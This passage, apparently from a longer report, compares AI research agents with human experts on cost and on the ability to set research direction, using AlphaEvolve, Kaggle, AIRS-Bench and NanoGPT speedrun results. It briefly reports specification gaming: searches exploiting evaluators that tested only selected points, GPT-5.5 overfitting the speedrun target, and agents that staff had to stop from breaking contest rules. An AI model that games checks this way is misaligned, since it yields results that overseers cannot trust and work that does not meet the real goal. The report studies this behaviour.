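Restating the problem had a clearer effect. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching under the old statement had. Mathematicians had written the old statement and they wrote the new one themselves, so neither came from the search.

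Georgiev and colleagues similarly report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They give no counts, but one pair of runs isolates the effect of a hint. The task was to build small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full number.

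For q = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points. Ignoring constant factors, the first kind of set leaves out about 94,000 of them and the second about a million. Although the hint contained only a target and no method, the person who supplied the hint had to know the mathematical literature.

Researchers also improved on AlphaEvolve's constructions of Nikodym sets in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve had built the sets from complicated surfaces. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added ideas from probability, which gave a construction that beat the best known one. They describe AlphaEvolve's version as a good starting point for human intuition.

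Designing the evaluator also took human judgement. Some searches tended toward stable but trivial solutions, so Georgiev and colleagues had to design evaluators that avoided them. Other searches exploited evaluators that tested a condition only at selected points when it should have held everywhere.

The few hours of expert time this preparation takes can be the largest expense of a search. At $150 an hour, three hours cost $450, while AlphaEvolve beat one published bound for a few dollars in model fees. In such a case, comparing searches by model fees alone would leave out nearly all of the cost.

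### Agents against contest entrants and published records

Kaggle contests provide thousands of human results on the same tasks that agents attempt, but not at the same budget. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs, AIRA2 averaged the 83.1st percentile on 30 contests after 72 hours and earned gold in 52.2% of runs. An average entrant would have lost to it. But no one recorded how long the entrants worked, which presumably ranged from a weekend to months. Many winning solutions are also public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that further search may simply give the model more chances to recall one.

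Published research results are a more demanding comparison. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning papers, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 6 with no detected shortcut. Four of these involved predicting molecular properties, and it beat the records by 8% to 29%. It also improved on the record by 10% in forecasting demand for shared rides and by 6% in working out what a pronoun refers to.

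Each run used eight GPUs for about 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours. The benchmark doesn't record what resources the earlier researchers used, so the result can't show which approach is more efficient. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the winning techniques as typical of Kaggle, such as averaging the predictions of several models, rather than fundamental advances. The earlier researchers may have been more interested in testing a new idea than in gaining the last few per cent of performance, which broad search is well suited to finding.

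In PaperBench, people with machine learning doctorates outscored the agents but had four times as long. The human score was also the best of three attempts, so it included some benefit from breadth. METR staff writing on joelbkr think the unequal times were perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours. They expect 2026 models to make better use of a longer limit. If they do, the human lead in PaperBench is a poor guide to how people and agents compare now.

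### The price of a 1% gain

The best evidence on cost comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. In an April 2026 review of the contest, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors over nearly two years. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Each record reduced the time by just over 4% on average.

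Each record builds on earlier ones, but the contest also has some breadth, because dozens of people have tried ideas and shared the ones that worked. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques that contributors imported directly from outside the contest, 3-fold to ones they adapted, and 1.6-fold to ones they invented for it. The optimizer Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of later records were inventions.

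To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors for its July study. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that improved the time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, this gave about 16 hours per 1%. METR valued contributors' time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

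The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and they used little compute. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each contributor spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all of their records, or around $300 per record.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. Each agent could run experiments on 32 GPUs at once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the programs. The table compares the two best agents with what people would achieve at the estimated rate. The third column leaves out changes that the contest's maintainer would reject.

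| | Gain for up to $10,000 | Gain the maintainer would accept | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at $2,500 per 1% | 4% | 4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | about 0.9% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | about 0.5% | $2,300 |

At this budget, people gained roughly three to four times as much per dollar, before accounting for the rejected changes. They also gained more in the same clock time, since one person working 40 hours over the same five days would gain about 2.5%. They used far less compute too. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, but less than a tenth of the cost of a typical human record.

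The agents gained little from extra experiments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which recombined a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The exceptions included a change to how the program loads its data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where the time went. The maintainer called it the "coolest one" of the batch. METR expects a better harness to make the same gains cheaper but not much larger.

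The comparison depends heavily on how much it costs people to achieve a 1% gain. If the cost is $1,000, the two horizons fall to $120 and $160. If it is $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400, and Opus 4.8 would have been better value than people at the end of its run. The true cost could well be above $2,500, because METR's figure excludes the research that contributors drew on and the time they spent discussing ideas. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours in a year on background thinking. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work for the six records in the interviews.

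The starting point also put the agents at a disadvantage, since record 78 already contained some improvements that AI had found. Under the apple-picking model, this left fewer improvements within the agents' reach.

### Ten thousand runs and a list of human ideas

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published in May by the AI company Prime Intellect (2026), describes a much broader search. The search used a version of the contest that fixes the model and the data, and entrants change mainly the optimizer and its settings to reach the target in the fewest training steps. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

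The agents relied partly on human work. The best public record was 3,225 steps when they began, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the runs. People lowered it by 235 steps while the agents worked, and the agents could read the new records. Both final recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contributor had published. Claude found Contra-Muon only after staff restarted a stalled session, because neither agent reliably checked for new entries after starting work.

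Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and none of the resulting ideas improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but they depended on people for new ones. The search was also partly guided by staff, who intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method.

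In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access, in 153 runs on eight GPUs each. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the agents received a baseline script and were told only that a better method existed. By then the human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model and date | Could read human records | Best result in steps | Human record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, May | yes | 2,930 | 2,990 |
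| GPT-5.5, May | yes | 2,950 | 2,990 |
| Claude Fable 5, August | no | 2,726 | 2,600 |
| Claude Opus 5, August | no | 2,920 | 2,600 |
| GPT-5.5, August | no | 3,234 | 2,600 |

GPT-5.5 did far worse without the human records, but its August run lasted only about a day, so the lack of outside ideas may explain only part of the drop. In May, before it received Claude's notes, it had reached only 3,296 steps even though it could read the public records.

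Fable 5 started from 3,290 steps and closed 82% of the gap to the human record, making half of that progress in the first 24 hours and the rest over about a week. It beat the best result from the two agents tested in May by 204 steps, using about 1,700 GPU-hours, roughly an eighth of what they used. Its training data may have included some relevant papers that older models hadn't seen. The result is also the best of several runs, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three per model and continued the most promising one after a day.

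Fable 5 and Opus 5 did best overall and also led when Prime Intellect compared models after equal numbers of experiments, so running more experiments doesn't explain their lead. Nearly all the models found similar ideas. Weaker models often dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. The stronger ones repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Interpreting results well, which is the researcher's job in human-guided iteration, helped more on this task than running more experiments.

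These results don't settle how agents' progress compares with people's in general. Prime Intellect cites another test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents given about 2.7 days on eight GPUs recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. No one has published how much labour went into the 2,600-step record, so its cost can't be compared with Fable 5's. None of these tests varied the number of agents on a team, so they don't replace the experiment Trammell proposed.

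### Whether models can now choose the direction

An optimist about breadth could reply that people no longer need to steer the search, since models can choose directions and restate problems themselves. The 2026 cases support the claim about choosing directions fairly well. In one of Prime Intellect's August runs, Kimi K3 took steps that a human researcher might have taken. It suggested that a calculation inside Muon might be too imprecise, built a small numerical model of the calculation, and found settings that made it almost exact. It then tried those settings in a real training run and dropped the idea when the error rose slightly.

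An agent called Station also found that the compiled code in the original speedrun was silently ignoring one of the settings, a problem people had missed for months. Station is one of four agents credited with records by April 2026, and each shared the credit with a person. METR rated none of the four records as a deep idea, but noted that they looked much like recent human ones. It couldn't tell how much direction the agents had received or how many attempts had failed.

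New methods have been much rarer. None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new one, and Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the cause is the models or the contest. People don't often invent new methods either, and two thirds of the human records since early 2025 used imported or adapted ideas. A single agent run also lasts only days, while the contest has been running for years.

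The speedruns provide little evidence about restating problems, because their rules fix the goal. When METR's agents departed from the intended problem, they tended to exploit its wording. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the error came within about 0.001 of the target. This change made the last steps faster, but the maintainer rejected it as too closely fitted to that target. AgentNAS comes closer to a useful restatement by having a language model design the search space for neural networks, though its best spaces drew on already published designs.

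Any conclusion about what models can't do may soon be out of date. In 24 hours on the same hardware, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and Fable 5 closed 41%. Stronger models have come out since August.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

Benchmarks cover only a small part of what an AI company does. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

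In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Both accounts could be right. He may have been describing gains that came after the period the October report covered. AI's help may also have prevented a slowdown as improvements became harder to find, in which case the index would have risen steadily even though AI was contributing a lot. METR points out that measuring AI's share of progress requires separate estimates of what human research and extra training compute contributed.

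The 88% figure is more informative about steering, since it implies that about one code change in eight needed no human direction or contribution. But fixing a typing error counts as one change, and so does introducing a new training method, so the share of research that AI directs could be well above or below one eighth.
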